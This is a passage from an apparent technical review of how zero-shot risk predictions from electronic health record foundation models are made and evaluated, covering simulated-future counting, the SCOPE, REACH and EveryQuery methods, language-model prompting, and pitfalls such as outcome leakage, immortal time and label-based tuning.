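The amount of computation required probably discourages some zero-shot tests. Pang and colleagues recommend linear probing partly because the model has to process each patient's record only once, whereas the RAVEN researchers generated 64 futures for each prediction when they tested rival next-token models. But other teams could have reduced the computation by testing a sample of patients, as Pang and colleagues did in their own zero-shot tests.

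The evidence that journal reviewers favour label-trained results is circumstantial. Zheng and colleagues found that most studies compared their pretrained model with standard supervised methods, such as logistic regression or a recurrent network trained from scratch. Authors may have expected reviewers to ask for this comparison, or may have wanted to know whether pretraining was worth the effort. A study can include both a supervised comparison and a zero-shot test. The RAVEN researchers, for example, compared their model's zero-shot predictions with those of a masked model fine-tuned on labels.

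Most developers of EHR models were already training classifiers before the field had a standard set of tests, though shared benchmarks probably helped keep the practice going. When Wornow and colleagues carried out their review, different papers used different tasks, and even tasks with the same name could have different definitions. EHRSHOT later gave researchers ready-made labels and training sets, and *Disease Risk Prediction Using Structured EHR Data* used it as one of its sources. A benchmark's test patients can also be used for zero-shot evaluation, as the RAVEN researchers did with EHRSHOT. However, they had to map Stanford's codes to those of their own hospital and lost some information in doing so. Following the benchmark's standard procedure with its own model would have avoided that work.

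Authors also have an incentive to report whichever method scores higher, and training on labels often does. In the RAVEN study, for example, the fine-tuned masked model had a higher AUROC than all three simulation-based models for each of seven diseases, at both two and five years. But training on labels does not always score higher. RAVEN itself, which makes zero-shot predictions without simulation, did about as well as the fine-tuned model, and PedsFM's zero-shot predictions of laboratory results beat its own probes. Developers may have run zero-shot tests and left out poor results, but a published paper would not normally reveal this.

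The best-supported cause is that older models could not forecast, which explains why much of the literature before 2024 stops at label-trained results. This matters less for newer models, because many of them can generate futures. Convenience and the expectation of a higher score are more likely explanations for those models, but the evidence for them is weaker.

### The case for testing with labels

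A hospital that has labels will normally use them. If it plans to train a readmission classifier on 20,000 past discharges, it needs to know how accurate that classifier will be. A zero-shot score measures the model without that training, which is not how the hospital intends to use it. Labels also let the hospital apply its own definition of readmission and correct predicted risks that are too high or too low.

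In the multi-center study, the shared Stanford model matched gradient boosting machines trained on all the local data, and it did 13% better than them when only a few labels were available. After the researchers continued its pretraining on local records, it needed fewer than 1% of the training examples to match the fully trained machines. For a hospital with some labels, this is a large reduction in the number of examples needed, and a zero-shot test would not have revealed it.

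Zheng and colleagues go further and suggest that ordinary supervised learning may be the better choice where a hospital has plenty of labels for a task and relatively few distinct codes. Such a hospital may not need a foundation model, and a label-trained comparison is the right way to test whether it does.

### Where labels are scarce

This argument is weaker for rare outcomes. Suppose a hospital discharges 20,000 patients a year and one in 1,000 develops a particular complication. At 20 cases a year, the hospital would need more than six years to collect the 128 positive examples in EHRSHOT's largest few-shot setting, plus more time to collect cases for testing. A zero-shot forecast needs no cases for training, so all 20 from the first year can be used for testing. The result would still be imprecise. If the true AUROC is 0.80, a standard approximation gives a standard error of about 0.06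 with 20 cases, or about 0.08 if half are used for training.

Long forecasts have a similar problem, because to train a classifier for five-year risk, a hospital needs patients whose records continue for five years after the prediction, or until the disease appears. The RAVEN paper points out that this requirement makes the labelled groups small and raises the risk of overfitting, in which a model learns accidental features of its training patients. Checking a zero-shot forecast requires the same long follow-up, but the hospital can test it on all the eligible patients.

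Label-trained methods can handle some new questions easily. If a hospital wants to predict readmission within 14 days instead of 30, a program can relabel past discharges quickly, and fitting another probe takes little compute. The work grows when the hospital wants to monitor many outcomes at once. The RAVEN comparison covered seven diseases and two time windows, which required fine-tuning the masked model 14 times. Labeling also takes more work when the outcome isn't coded and a clinician has to read each chart to find it, but a zero-shot model can't easily predict such an outcome either, because its vocabulary has no token for it. A new disease is also a problem for both approaches. When COVID-19 appeared in 2020, hospitals had no past cases to train on, and a model pretrained in 2019 would have had no token for the new diagnosis code.

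Small hospitals may also lack the data to pretrain a model or the staff to build labelled datasets. Computing costs may not be the main obstacle. Zheng and colleagues estimate that pretraining Med-BERT took about a week on a powerful graphics processor and cost roughly $11,000, but it required the records of 28 million patients. A small hospital would therefore have to use someone else's model, and if it couldn't train a classifier, it would depend on that model's own forecasts. The multi-center study cannot show whether those forecasts would be accurate, because its researchers had local labels at both sites.

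A hospital with no labels could not check a model's zero-shot forecasts before using them. Zero-shot prediction is easier to justify at a hospital with enough known outcomes to test a model but too few to train one well. In 2023, Wornow and colleagues proposed that researchers report each score with the number of training examples used. EHRSHOT's curves start at one example per class. If they started at zero, they could show such a hospital how many labels it would need before a trained classifier outperformed the model's zero-shot forecast.

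## How a prediction is made without labels

The standard way to get a zero-shot prediction from a model of structured records is to simulate a patient's possible futures and count how many contain the outcome, as ETHOS and Comet do. This method is simple, but it takes a lot of computing and is imprecise for rare outcomes. Of the alternatives published in 2026, SCOPE and REACH get more information from each simulated future, while EveryQuery needs no simulation.

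### Counting outcomes in simulated futures

Renc, Grzeszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of electronic medical records for adaptive risk estimation*, describe the counting method as they used it with ETHOS. For the invented patient with diabetes, discharged on 25 July, it would work like this:

1. Starting after "inpatient end", a program extends the record one token at a time, drawing each token at random with the model's probabilities.
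2. The simulation stops at the first "inpatient start", which is the outcome, at a death, which rules out a readmission, or once 30 simulated days have passed.
3. The program repeats steps 1 and 2 until it has K futures. If M of them contain a readmission, the estimated risk is M/K.

Renc and colleagues used 100 futures per patient, and *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* used 20. Some futures reach a length limit before the 30 days are over, and researchers have to decide how to treat them.

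Both *Sequence Composition* and the Comet researchers sampled at a temperature of 1, so they drew each token with the probability the model gave it. A lower temperature favours the most likely tokens, which can improve generated text but would usually make rare events in a simulated future rarer than the model predicts.

The simulated clock is approximate because each time token covers a range. For each token, Waxler and colleagues advance Comet's clock by the geometric mean of the shortest and longest times in the range (the square root of their product). Suppose one simulated future has a gap of 3–7 days before an office visit, 1–2 weeks before a blood test, and another 1–2 weeks before an admission. The clock reads 4.6 + 9.9 + 9.9 = 24.4 days at the admission, so this future counts as a readmission within 30 days, although the three gaps could add up to anywhere from 17 to 35 days.

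If the simulations continue past the first outcome, the same set of simulated futures can be used to answer many questions, including ones about combinations of events. In the hospital stays that Renc and colleagues studied, 1.85% of patients died, 15.44% went to intensive care and 9.01% had an unusually long stay. These figures add up to 26.3%, but only 20.39% of patients had at least one of the three outcomes, because some had two or more. Counting each simulated future once accounts for this overlap. It also accounts for competing events, since a simulated patient who dies on day 8 cannot have a ten-day stay.

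### The error from sampling too few futures

Let p be the model's probability of the outcome, which is the share of simulated futures that would contain it if the number of futures were unlimited. The standard error of an estimate of p from K futures is √(p(1 − p)/K).

If a patient has p = 0.01 and a study samples 20 futures, the chance that none of them contains the outcome is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. The standard error is √(0.01 × 0.99/20), about 0.022, which is more than twice the risk itself. The estimate can't be 1%, because the lowest possible values with 20 futures are 0 and 5%. With 100 futures, the standard error is 0.010, as large as the risk. Reducing it to a tenth of the risk would take 9,900 futures.

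An estimate of zero is weak evidence that a patient is safe, because a patient whose true p was 14% would still have about a 5% chance of showing no event in 20 futures.

When counts are low, many patients tie at zero. In the AUROC, a tie between a patient with the outcome and one without it counts as half a correct ranking, the same as guessing. Differences between low counts are also partly due to chance, so a low-risk patient with one event can rank above a high-risk patient with none.

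Estimating a model's probabilities from too few simulated futures can greatly lower its measured AUROC. Suppose, as an invented example, that the model's own probability is 5% for every patient who will develop a disease and 0.5% for every patient who won't. These probabilities rank the patients perfectly, so their AUROC is 1. If researchers estimate them from 20 futures per patient, the expected AUROC is 0.78. With 100 futures per patient from the same model, it is 0.98.

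For very rare outcomes, even 100 futures are far too few. *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models*, the paper that introduced SCOPE and REACH, gives the example of an outcome that affects one patient in 10,000. A patient with ten times the average risk would receive a higher score than an average patient only 9.4% of the time, and in nearly all other cases the two would tie.

Sampling noise can also make a well-calibrated model look badly calibrated. If every patient has a true risk of 1% and the model's p is 0.01 for each, about 17% of patients will get an estimate of 5% from 20 futures. Only 1% of that group will have the event. The average estimate over all patients remains correct, because the fraction of futures with the event is an unbiased estimate of p.

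A poor zero-shot AUROC may therefore reflect the estimator rather than the model. Researchers can check by increasing K, the number of simulated futures per patient. For Comet, Waxler and colleagues found that accuracy rose with K and began to level off at around 64, and that predictions of new diseases, the rarest outcomes in the comparison, were the most sensitive to K. *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction*, the RAVEN study, found that the simulation-based models also levelled off at around 64 futures but still scored below RAVEN's single-pass predictions. A flat curve is less informative for the rarest outcomes. If an outcome has a probability of one in 10,000, even 256 futures contain only 0.026 events on average, so most patients would tie at zero however good the model was.

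### SCOPE and REACH

At each simulated step, the model assigns a probability to every token, including the one for the outcome, but plain counting uses only the token that the program draws. A future in which readmission had a 10% probability at one step but didn't happen counts as zero, just like one in which readmission was never likely.

In principle, one could avoid sampling by adding up the probabilities of all futures that contain the outcome, but there are too many to add up. Comet's vocabulary has 7,105 tokens, which allows about 50 million sequences of two tokens and 360 billion of three. *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Boyd, Showalter and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem for questions such as whether event A will happen before event B. Its method allows only tokens consistent with the answer of interest at each step, rescales their probabilities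 to add up to 1, and then weights each sampled sequence to correct for the restriction. In one test on the language model GPT-2, this cut the variance sixfold for the same amount of computing.

SCOPE and REACH apply related ideas to patient records. Write pₜ for the probability that the t-th simulated token is the outcome, given everything before it. SCOPE, the Sum of Conditional Outcome Probability Estimates, simulates futures in the normal way and gives each one the score

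S = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T,

where T is the step at which the outcome appears or the time window ends, whichever comes first. The patient's estimated risk is the average of S over the K futures. The estimate is unbiased because the errors at each step cancel on average. With probability pₜ the outcome occurs and the sum is too low by 1 − pₜ, and with probability 1 − pₜ it doesn't occur and the sum is too high by pₜ. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses next-token probabilities in a similar way for language models, to check estimates of events as rare as one in a billion.

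REACH, or Risk Estimation from Anticipated Conditional Hazards, never lets the outcome happen in the simulation. At each step it records pₜ, sets the probability of the outcome token to zero, rescales the other probabilities and draws from those. When the window ends, the future's score is

R = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_T),

where T is now always the end of the window. This is the probability that the outcome would have occurred at some point along that path. The estimated risk is again the average over K futures.

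Suppose the 30 days after discharge contain just three simulated steps, and the probability of an admission is 0.02 at the first, 0.10 at the second and 0.05 at the third, whatever else happens. The true value of p is then 1 − 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.1621. A single simulated future can go four ways:

| What the simulation produces | Probability | Counting | SCOPE | REACH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission at step 1 | 0.0200 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.1621 |
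| Admission at step 2 | 0.0980 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.1621 |
| Admission at step 3 | 0.0441 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.1621 |
| No admission | 0.8379 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.1621 |
| Average score | | 0.1621 | 0.1621 | 0.1621 |
| Standard deviation | | 0.37 | 0.025 | 0 |

All three methods are right on average, but a single count is always 0 or 1, while a single SCOPE score is usually close to the true value. REACH gives exactly the true value because the only uncertainty in this example is whether an admission happens, and REACH calculates that probability instead of sampling it.

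In a real record, the rest of the future also varies. The patient may develop an infection in one simulated future and recover in another, and pₜ differs between them. The variance of a single count is therefore the sum of the variance of R across futures and the average of R(1 − R), which is the randomness that remains within each future. REACH removes the second part and keeps the first, so its variance is never higher than that of counting. The gain is small when the events before an outcome nearly determine whether it happens, because R is then close to 0 or 1.

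SCOPE sums the probabilities the model gives the outcome at each step, so its estimate can exceed 1. For example, probabilities of 0.6 at one step and 0.7 at the next add up to 1.3. Capping the sum at 1 biases the estimate. In simulations with simple artificial sequences, SCOPE had lower variance than counting for unlikely outcomes, but higher variance once the true probability exceeded about 0.8.

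SCOPE requires less computation than REACH when a hospital wants to monitor many outcomes, because it uses the same simulated futures for all of them. REACH needs extra simulation for each outcome, because it regenerates every future that contains the outcome from the point just before it occurs. For an outcome with a 2% risk, REACH generates about two new endings per 100 futures.

The researchers tested both methods on 11 outcomes in MIMIC-IV and on 10 of those in records from the University of Chicago's health system. They trained a model with about a billion parameters on each dataset and made predictions 24 hours into a hospital stay. They measured how many simulated tokens per patient each method needed to come within 0.01 of the AUROC from counting with 100 futures. The table shows the results for five outcomes, in thousands of tokens.

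| Outcome | MIMIC-IV: counting | SCOPE | REACH | Chicago: counting | SCOPE | REACH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission to intensive care | 30 | 30 | 31 | 73 | 55 | 53 |
| Mechanical ventilation | 33 | 36 | 26 | 73 | 92 | 66 |
| Fast heart rate | 24 | 27 | 21 | 55 | 46 | 19 |
| Death in hospital | 33 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 101 | 28 | 29 |
| Very low potassium | 51 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 138 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

For very low potassium, one simulated future per patient was enough to match the full count. Rare laboratory results like this one raise the average reduction in simulated futures to about 21-fold in MIMIC-IV, so the median is more representative. The median reduction was 2.5-fold for SCOPE and 2.7-fold for REACH in MIMIC-IV, and 3.2-fold and 3.4-fold in Chicago. The estimates for single outcomes are uncertain. For example, SCOPE's reduction for deaths in Chicago was 3.7-fold, with a 95% interval from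 1.0 to 11.4.

In MIMIC-IV, REACH helped least with predicting admission to intensive care. Doctors usually decide to admit a patient after signs such as worsening laboratory results are already in the record, so there is little uncertainty left for REACH to remove.

For the rarest outcomes, the AUROC from counting was still rising at 100 futures. Matching the AUROC at that count is therefore an easy test, and a zero-shot result based on 100 counted futures may understate what the model can do.

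Neither method corrects a mistake in the model. If the model assigns readmission twice its true probability, REACH will estimate that inflated probability more precisely. Both methods also need the outcome to be a single token. In the ETHOS scheme, E11, the code for type 2 diabetes, is one token, so both methods could estimate the risk of any such diagnosis. The more specific code E11.65 is two tokens, so researchers would have to add a special token for it to the records before pretraining.

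### The cost of simulation

To measure how long counting takes, the same researchers repeated the work of Renc and colleagues, which required 4.3 million simulated futures, or 100 for each of about 43,000 predictions. Based on a one-hour run, they estimated that the original code would take about 1,537 hours on an A100 graphics processor, or roughly two minutes per prediction. Rewriting the code, mainly to store intermediate results instead of recomputing them at every token, reduced the total to about 165 hours.

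Generating fewer futures reduces computing time further. In the same experiment, counting deaths in 100 futures gave an AUROC of 0.925, and REACH matched this with ten. If computing time is proportional to the number of futures, the two changes together would reduce the two minutes to between one and two seconds. For predicting admission to intensive care, however, REACH needed 82 futures to match the result of counting in 100.

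The time saved matters most if a hospital wants to update its predictions whenever a new result arrives. Even two minutes may be acceptable for a single prediction at discharge.

### EveryQuery: giving the model the question

A next-token model simulates a patient's possible futures without being given the question, and a program then extracts the answer from them. The simulated futures are the same whether the hospital wants to predict readmission or kidney failure. EveryQuery (Chandak et al.) instead takes the question as part of its input.

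A basic query has the form (c, w), where c is a code and w is a window of time. The code can be a broad category, such as any kind of discharge. Asked at discharge, the readmission question is (admission, 0 to 30 days). A window can also start or end at an event, and a query can include conditions about the future. Asked during the hospital stay, the same question would be (admission, discharge to 30 days later), on the condition that (death, now to discharge) is false.

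The network takes the patient's most recent 256 events, any conditions and the window, and produces a vector h. The probability for code c is σ(h·e_c + b_c), where the vector e_c represents the code, b_c is a constant for that code, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), as in linear probing. Since h doesn't depend on c, a single pass gives a probability for every code in the vocabulary over the same window.

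For pretraining, Chandak and colleagues built five million examples. Each paired a random point in a random patient's history with five random windows, which could last from one day to five years or end at an event. A program checked the later record for the codes that appeared in each window. Training minimises −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p), averaged over all codes and windows, where p is the model's predicted probability that a code appears in a window, and y is 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't. With MIMIC-IV's vocabulary of 11,476 codes, each example supplies about 57,000 yes-or-no answers.

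Some of these answers are very close to task labels. A random window of about 30 days that starts near a discharge shows whether the patient was readmitted, which is what a readmission label records. The predictions still count as zero-shot because the researchers generated the questions without reference to the test tasks and did no separate training for any of them. But EveryQuery was trained directly on this type of question, while a next-token model is trained only to predict one step at a time.

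Chandak and colleagues trained EveryQuery separately on three datasets: MIMIC-IV, records from a large academic medical centre, and NWICU (a smaller public intensive care database). For comparison, they trained a next-token model on each dataset, used it to simulate 20 futures per patient, and counted the outcomes in those futures.

| Dataset | Patients | Tasks | EveryQuery's mean AUROC | Gain over simulation (95% interval) | Tasks on which EveryQuery scored higher |
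|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 240,000 | 38 | 0.849 | 0.143 (0.117 to 0.170) | 100% |
| Academic medical centre | 1.9 million | 100 | 0.836 | 0.127 (0.105 to 0.148) | 94% |
| NWICU | 24,000 | 27 | 0.866 | 0.016 (−0.004 to 0.038) | 67% |

The difference on NWICU, the smallest dataset, was not statistically significant. The researchers also generated a second set of tasks at random instead of choosing them for clinical relevance. EveryQuery scored higher on 95% of these tasks from NWICU and on all of those from the other two datasets.

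The choice of 20 futures makes these gains hard to interpret. On MIMIC-IV and at the medical centre, EveryQuery's advantage was largest for rare outcomes, where counting 20 futures works worst. Some of the advantage could disappear if the same next-token model used SCOPE, REACH or several hundred futures.

Simulating too few futures can't fully explain why simulation did worse than EveryQuery, though. About 39% of the MIMIC-IV patients left intensive care within a day of the prediction, and for this outcome EveryQuery had an AUROC of 0.798, compared with 0.564 for simulation. When the risk is 39%, an estimate from 20 simulated futures has a standard error of 0.11. That much noise would probably lower the AUROC by only a few hundredths, so most of the gap must have another cause, such as errors in when events happen in the simulated futures.

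Simulation also did better than EveryQuery on some tasks. For all outpatients at the medical centre, its AUROC for an emergency visit within a year was 0.821, compared with 0.728 for EveryQuery. For an emergency visit within 30 days, simulation scored 0.762 and EveryQuery 0.662. Only 2.5% of patients had the 30-day outcome, so 20 simulated futures can be enough to rank patients usefully even for a rare outcome.

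Some of the medical centre's 100 tasks are also near-duplicates. Ten involve predicting whether a patient with heart failure will be admitted within a year, and nine of those differ only in which drug the patient must not receive in the first 30 days. EveryQuery scored about 0.74 and simulation about 0.70 on each of the ten.

The reduction in computation is clearer. EveryQuery needed 7.76 billion arithmetic operations per question, about 580 times fewer than the average of 4.52 trillion needed to simulate 20 futures. If a hospital answered 50 questions about each patient from the same 20 futures, the reduction would fall to about 12-fold, unless several questions shared a window and EveryQuery could answer them together. Compared with SCOPE using a single future, the reduction for one question would be about 29-fold.

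One advantage of simulation is that its answers always agree with one another. A simulated future with an admission in the first 30 days also has one in the first 60, so the risk estimated from a single pool of futures can't fall as the window gets longer. EveryQuery calculates each answer separately, so it has to learn this rule. Its probabilities rose with the length of the window for 98.5% of patient-code combinations in MIMIC-IV but only 87.5% in NWICU.

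EveryQuery can also answer only questions that its query format can express, although several queries can sometimes be combined. Chandak and colleagues, for example, used three types of query to estimate how the chance of remaining free of an event changes over time. A simulated future contains a whole sequence of events, so a program can check it for any pattern, including the full Columbia definition of type 2 diabetes.

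### Prompting a language model with a record

A general language model can also make a zero-shot prediction if given the structured record as text and a question about it. Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, give an invented example from an emergency department. The record, written in JSON (a text format that pairs each field's name with its value), describes a 67-year-old man who arrived by ambulance with shortness of breath, a heart rate of 118 and an oxygen saturation of 91%. The question is whether the visit will end in hospital admission.

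The prompt labels each possible answer with a letter, and the program reads the scores the model gives those letters as the next token, so the model doesn't have to write an answer. If the scores are ℓ₁ for "yes" and ℓ₂ for "no", the basic probability of "yes" is exp(ℓ₁)/(exp(ℓ₁) + exp(ℓ₂)). For example, scores of 2.0 and 3.5 give 18%. Lee and colleagues then adjust the result slightly with fixed settings. *From Many to Meaningful* (2026) similarly compares the probabilities of two answers to screen patients for chronic kidney disease. Reading the probability directly avoids the sampling error of repeated simulation and the work of interpreting a written reply.

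The text can keep exact values, such as the invented patient's creatinine of 1.7 mg/dL, whereas ETHOS receives only the bin for that value. But a long record may not fit in the prompt, and for their hospital tasks Lee and colleagues included only the previous year of the record, in a compact form.

One pass through a language model can also take a lot of compute. MedJev has nine billion parameters, and a common rule of thumb is two operations per parameter for each token. By that estimate, a 1,000-token prompt would take about 18 trillion operations, four times as many as the 20 simulated futures in the EveryQuery comparison. It can still be practical because the computer processes the prompt's tokens in parallel instead of generating them one after another, and Lee and colleagues report that their model runs on a laptop.

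## What a sound zero-shot test requires

Zero-shot tests differ greatly in difficulty, and mistakes in choosing patients, inputs or simulated futures can give a high score to a model that does little real forecasting.

### Grades of zero-shot prediction

In the most common test, the pretraining data and the test patients come from the same hospital. Chandak and colleagues note that developers generally train and test a model within one dataset, because the vocabulary is specific to the institution. Such a test shows whether the model can predict an outcome without labels at the hospital that supplied its pretraining data. Adding datasets does not necessarily make the test harder. *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* reports results from Boston, Seoul and a group of American intensive care units, but its researchers trained a new model from scratch for each dataset.

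Zero-shot transfer is a stricter test because the pretraining data includes nothing from the test hospital. One evaluation in *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* meets this standard by testing RAVEN on Stanford's EHRSHOT patients without further training.

Papers on language models can use "zero-shot" in yet another sense. In *EHR-R1* (2025), which introduces a language model for analysing health records, it means prompting the model with questions about an unseen dataset. A model can meet that definition even if it was previously trained on labelled examples of similar tasks from another hospital.

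A test is also a borderline case of zero-shot evaluation if pretraining has already trained the model to predict the outcome code, as MOTOR's does with time-to-event targets and EveryQuery's does with random questions. Both models can make predictions without task labels, so a report should state which outcomes the pretraining targets included.

A test is also hard to classify as zero-shot when the model has been trained on labels for a related task. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Patient Trajectories for Clinical Reasoning in EHR Foundation Models*, trained ETHOS further by rewarding simulated futures that were correct about whether a patient returned to hospital within 30 days. In one version, the AUROC for readmission to intensive care within two years rose from 0.748 to 0.774. That prediction is zero-shot in the literal sense, because the model had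 received no labels for intensive care readmission, but it had received labels for a very similar outcome.

### Fixing the task before the test

Loose definitions make results hard to compare and let researchers adjust a task after seeing the scores. *ACES* (Xu, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier attempt to reproduce studies that used MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV. More than half the time, the team attempting this could not reliably reconstruct the patient group a study described, and many group sizes differed by up to 25%.

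Two shared tools address this problem. The Medical Event Data Standard (MEDS) stores every record as a series of events, each with a time, a code and sometimes a number. *A Collection of Innovations in Medical AI for patient records in 2024* (2025) describes it as a lightweight schema that lets the same software work on different datasets. ACES is a language for defining tasks on such data. It separates the local names of events, called predicates, from the time windows that define the task. For readmission, the predicates specify the codes for "discharge" and "admission". The rest of the definition makes each discharge a prediction time, allows everything before it as input, and assigns the label "yes" if an admission follows within 30 days. To use the same definition, another hospital has to change only the predicates.

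Writing a task down this way also exposes conditions that are easy to miss. In the ACES example for death in hospital, the model receives the first 24 hours of a stay, but the task includes only patients who are still in hospital at 48 hours, which nobody can know at 24 hours. Suppose a model simulates 100 futures for one patient. Ten end in discharge and five in death before 48 hours, and four of the remaining 85 end in death in hospital later. Across all 100 futures, the patient's risk of dying in hospital is 9%, but the risk that matches the task is 4/85, or 4.7%. A zero-shot forecast therefore has to exclude the simulated futures that end before 48 hours, or it will estimate a different risk from the one being tested.

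Epidemiologists call a period that patients must survive to enter a study "immortal time". *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026) includes avoiding this kind of error in the first stage of its plan for testing sepsis models. RAVEN's main test has a similar condition. The researchers dropped every prediction followed by the disease within a year, to avoid counting the detection of illnesses doctors may already have suspected as successes. The two-year task therefore covers only diseases that first appear in the second year. A hospital could not apply that exclusion when making a prediction.

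Studies define even a simple outcome such as readmission differently. EHRSHOT excludes patients who return on the day of discharge. Nagarathnam and colleagues exclude returns within 24 hours, which are often transfers between hospitals or recording errors. *Sequence Composition* counts any new admission within 30 days. Whichever definition researchers choose, they should use it for both the real records and the simulated futures.

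### Information from after the prediction time

Outcome leakage occurs when the input contains information that became available only after the prediction time. The general remedy, as *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) explains, is to record both when each piece of information became available and the time it refers to. Chanci and colleagues were more cautious and left diagnosis codes, which hospitals often finalise late, out of PedsFM altogether. This removed one source of leakage, but also useful facts about children's earlier illnesses.

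A sound test also needs a rule for events that share a timestamp with the prediction point. For predictions at the start of a hospital stay, Nagarathnam and colleagues end the input at the token that opens the stay, which excludes everything else recorded at that instant. They also withhold the main diagnosis when predicting length of stay, although the previous version of their model received it. *Sequence Composition* includes all of these same-timestamp events, which is safe only if staff knew all of them at that moment.

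End dates can leak information as well. A drug order that began before the prediction may have an end date three months after it, which suggests that the patient was still alive then. *HealthAgentBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on EHRSHOT tasks, keeps only the test patients' events that started before the first prediction time and blanks any end dates after that time.

### Patients who can still develop the disease

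Codes for chronic diseases recur across visits, so a model can score well by repeating codes already in the record. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients already have a code for high blood pressure, and 90 of them receive it again in the following year. Of the other 900, 45 receive it for the first time. A rule that predicts the code only for patients who already have it has an AUROC of 0.83 across all 1,000 patients. Among the 900 without an earlier code, the rule gives everyone the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5.

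A test of disease prediction should therefore include only patients without the disease and count only its first onset. The RAVEN researchers measured how much repeated codes raise scores. To test first onset, they defined each disease by a set of diagnosis and drug codes and excluded patients with any of these codes in their history. Drug codes matter because a patient may take a medicine for dementia before the diagnosis appears in the record.

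The first diagnosis in a patient's record does not always mark the onset of the disease. A patient who has just moved to a new hospital may already have asthma that nobody there has coded. For new asthma, Nagarathnam and colleagues require at least two visits in the previous two years without a qualifying diagnosis, which gives existing asthma some chance to appear in the record. They then count the outcome only if asthma is diagnosed at two outpatient visits or at one emergency visit or hospital stay, so a single tentative code at an office visit is not enough.

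Some outcomes recur, and predicting the next occurrence is useful. Nagarathnam and colleagues' tests of asthma attacks and sickle cell crises include patients who have had them before. For such outcomes, the model should at least do better than copying events from the patient's past. The researchers used this kind of copying as a baseline when they predicted the events of a single visit. They tried eight lookback periods for the baseline, from one month to the full history, and used the one that scored best.

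The test group should also exclude people who are obviously not at risk. If half of the patients without prostate cancer are women, a rule that only ranks men above women has an AUROC of 0.75. The RAVEN researchers repeated their tests on narrower groups, such as men for prostate cancer and people aged 65 or over for dementia.

Missing follow-up is harder to handle. Suppose 20 of 100 discharged patients return within 30 days, 60 have later records that show they did not, and 20 have records that stop. If researchers exclude the last group, as *Sequence Composition* does, the measured readmission rate is 20/80, or 25%. The true rate could be from 20 to 40%. In practice, about 20% of the discharges in Xiao and colleagues' original training data lacked enough follow-up.

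Nagarathnam and colleagues reduce the problem by testing predictions of death only for visits in 2022 and 2023, which leaves at least a year of follow-up before their data end. Because this rule selects visits by date, it does not favour patients who had an event. But the records may miss deaths at home, so the outcome is a recorded death rather than any death.

### Keeping test patients and later years out of pretraining

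Researchers have to split the data by patient before pretraining, as in EHRSHOT, so that the test patients' futures stay out of the training data. They should also fit every preprocessing step, such as setting the boundaries of laboratory bins, on the training patients alone. *Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation* (2026) also excluded test patients when choosing the model design, deciding when to stop training, and calibrating the model.

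*Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies* (2026) shows how much scores can be inflated when the same patients appear in both training and test data. The researchers trained models to classify chest X-rays with the help of patients' records. With overlapping patients, the models that used only records scored 0.791 on F2, which combines precision and recall but gives recall more weight. A lookup table with no training scored 0.788, because it found an exact copy of the record for 78% of the test X-rays. When the researchers separated the patients, the record-only models' score fell to 0.280, about the same as labelling everyone positive. These classifiers were trained on labels, but a pretrained model can also memorise records.

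Splitting data by patient does not test whether a model will keep working as drugs, coding rules and patients change. Nagarathnam and colleagues' pretraining data run to April 2025, so they cover the years used to test mortality predictions. A time-based test could, for example, use a model pretrained on records up to the end of 2023 to make predictions for discharges in 2024. Some patients would appear in both periods, as in real use. This is acceptable if pretraining includes nothing from after the cutoff, though it helps to report results for new patients separately.

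### Choices that use labels

Test labels can influence a zero-shot result even if the model never trains on them. If researchers try five sampling temperatures and report the one with the highest AUROC, they have used the test labels to choose it. The same is true if they choose the stopping rule, prompt wording or model version this way. RAVEN's three versions had AUROCs of 0.572, 0.604 and 0.672 for coeliac disease at Stanford, with only 21 positive cases. The researchers reported all three. Reporting only the best version for each disease would have exaggerated the performance a hospital could expect.

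Two studies of pretraining data illustrate the difference between making choices based on test results and making them using separate patients. In *Pretraining EHR Foundation Models with Patient-Aware Sampling*, Placidi, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied a setting, α, that controls how much more often patients with long records appear in training. They compared six values on two tasks in two versions of MIMIC-IV. The average AUROC ranged from 0.774 to 0.792, against 0.787 for the usual method. They chose the best value, α = 0.6, and included the scores they had used to choose it in their main results. On all four tasks in the older version of the data, their method averaged an AUROC of 0.842, compared with 0.834 for the usual method.

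*Sequence Composition*, published in October with the same lead author, chose α on validation patients and trained each model five times. Patient sampling had an average AUROC of 0.839, compared with 0.844 for the usual method. The training procedure differed somewhat from the one used in July, so this was not an exact repeat, but the July gain of 0.008 could easily have come from chance and selection. Placidi and colleagues warn that their evaluation is noisy and that they could not repeat every experiment.

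Choosing settings on validation patients keeps the test data out of the choice, but it still uses task labels. Without labels, researchers would have to choose by something like the error in predicting the next token. In the October study, the best-performing method had the lowest such error at α = 1, where its average AUROC on validation patients was 0.834. The researchers instead used the labels to choose α = 0.8, where the AUROC was 0.861. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the difference is uncertain, but it suggests that labels can help considerably before a "zero-shot" test begins.

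Researchers can also choose tasks that happen to suit their model. Chandak and colleagues guard against this by using random tasks, each with at least 40 positive cases. They support this approach by citing *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026), which found that models' relative performance on random tasks tracks their relative performance on expert-written tasks.

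### Unfinished futures

A simulated future is unfinished if it reaches the token limit before the outcome, a competing event or the end of the time window. Placidi and colleagues discard unfinished futures and estimate risk from the rest, as do *Sequence Composition* and *Autoregressive EHR Foundation Models with Multimodal Inputs* (2026). The last of these uses a limit of 4,096 tokens, as the other two do for most of their tests.

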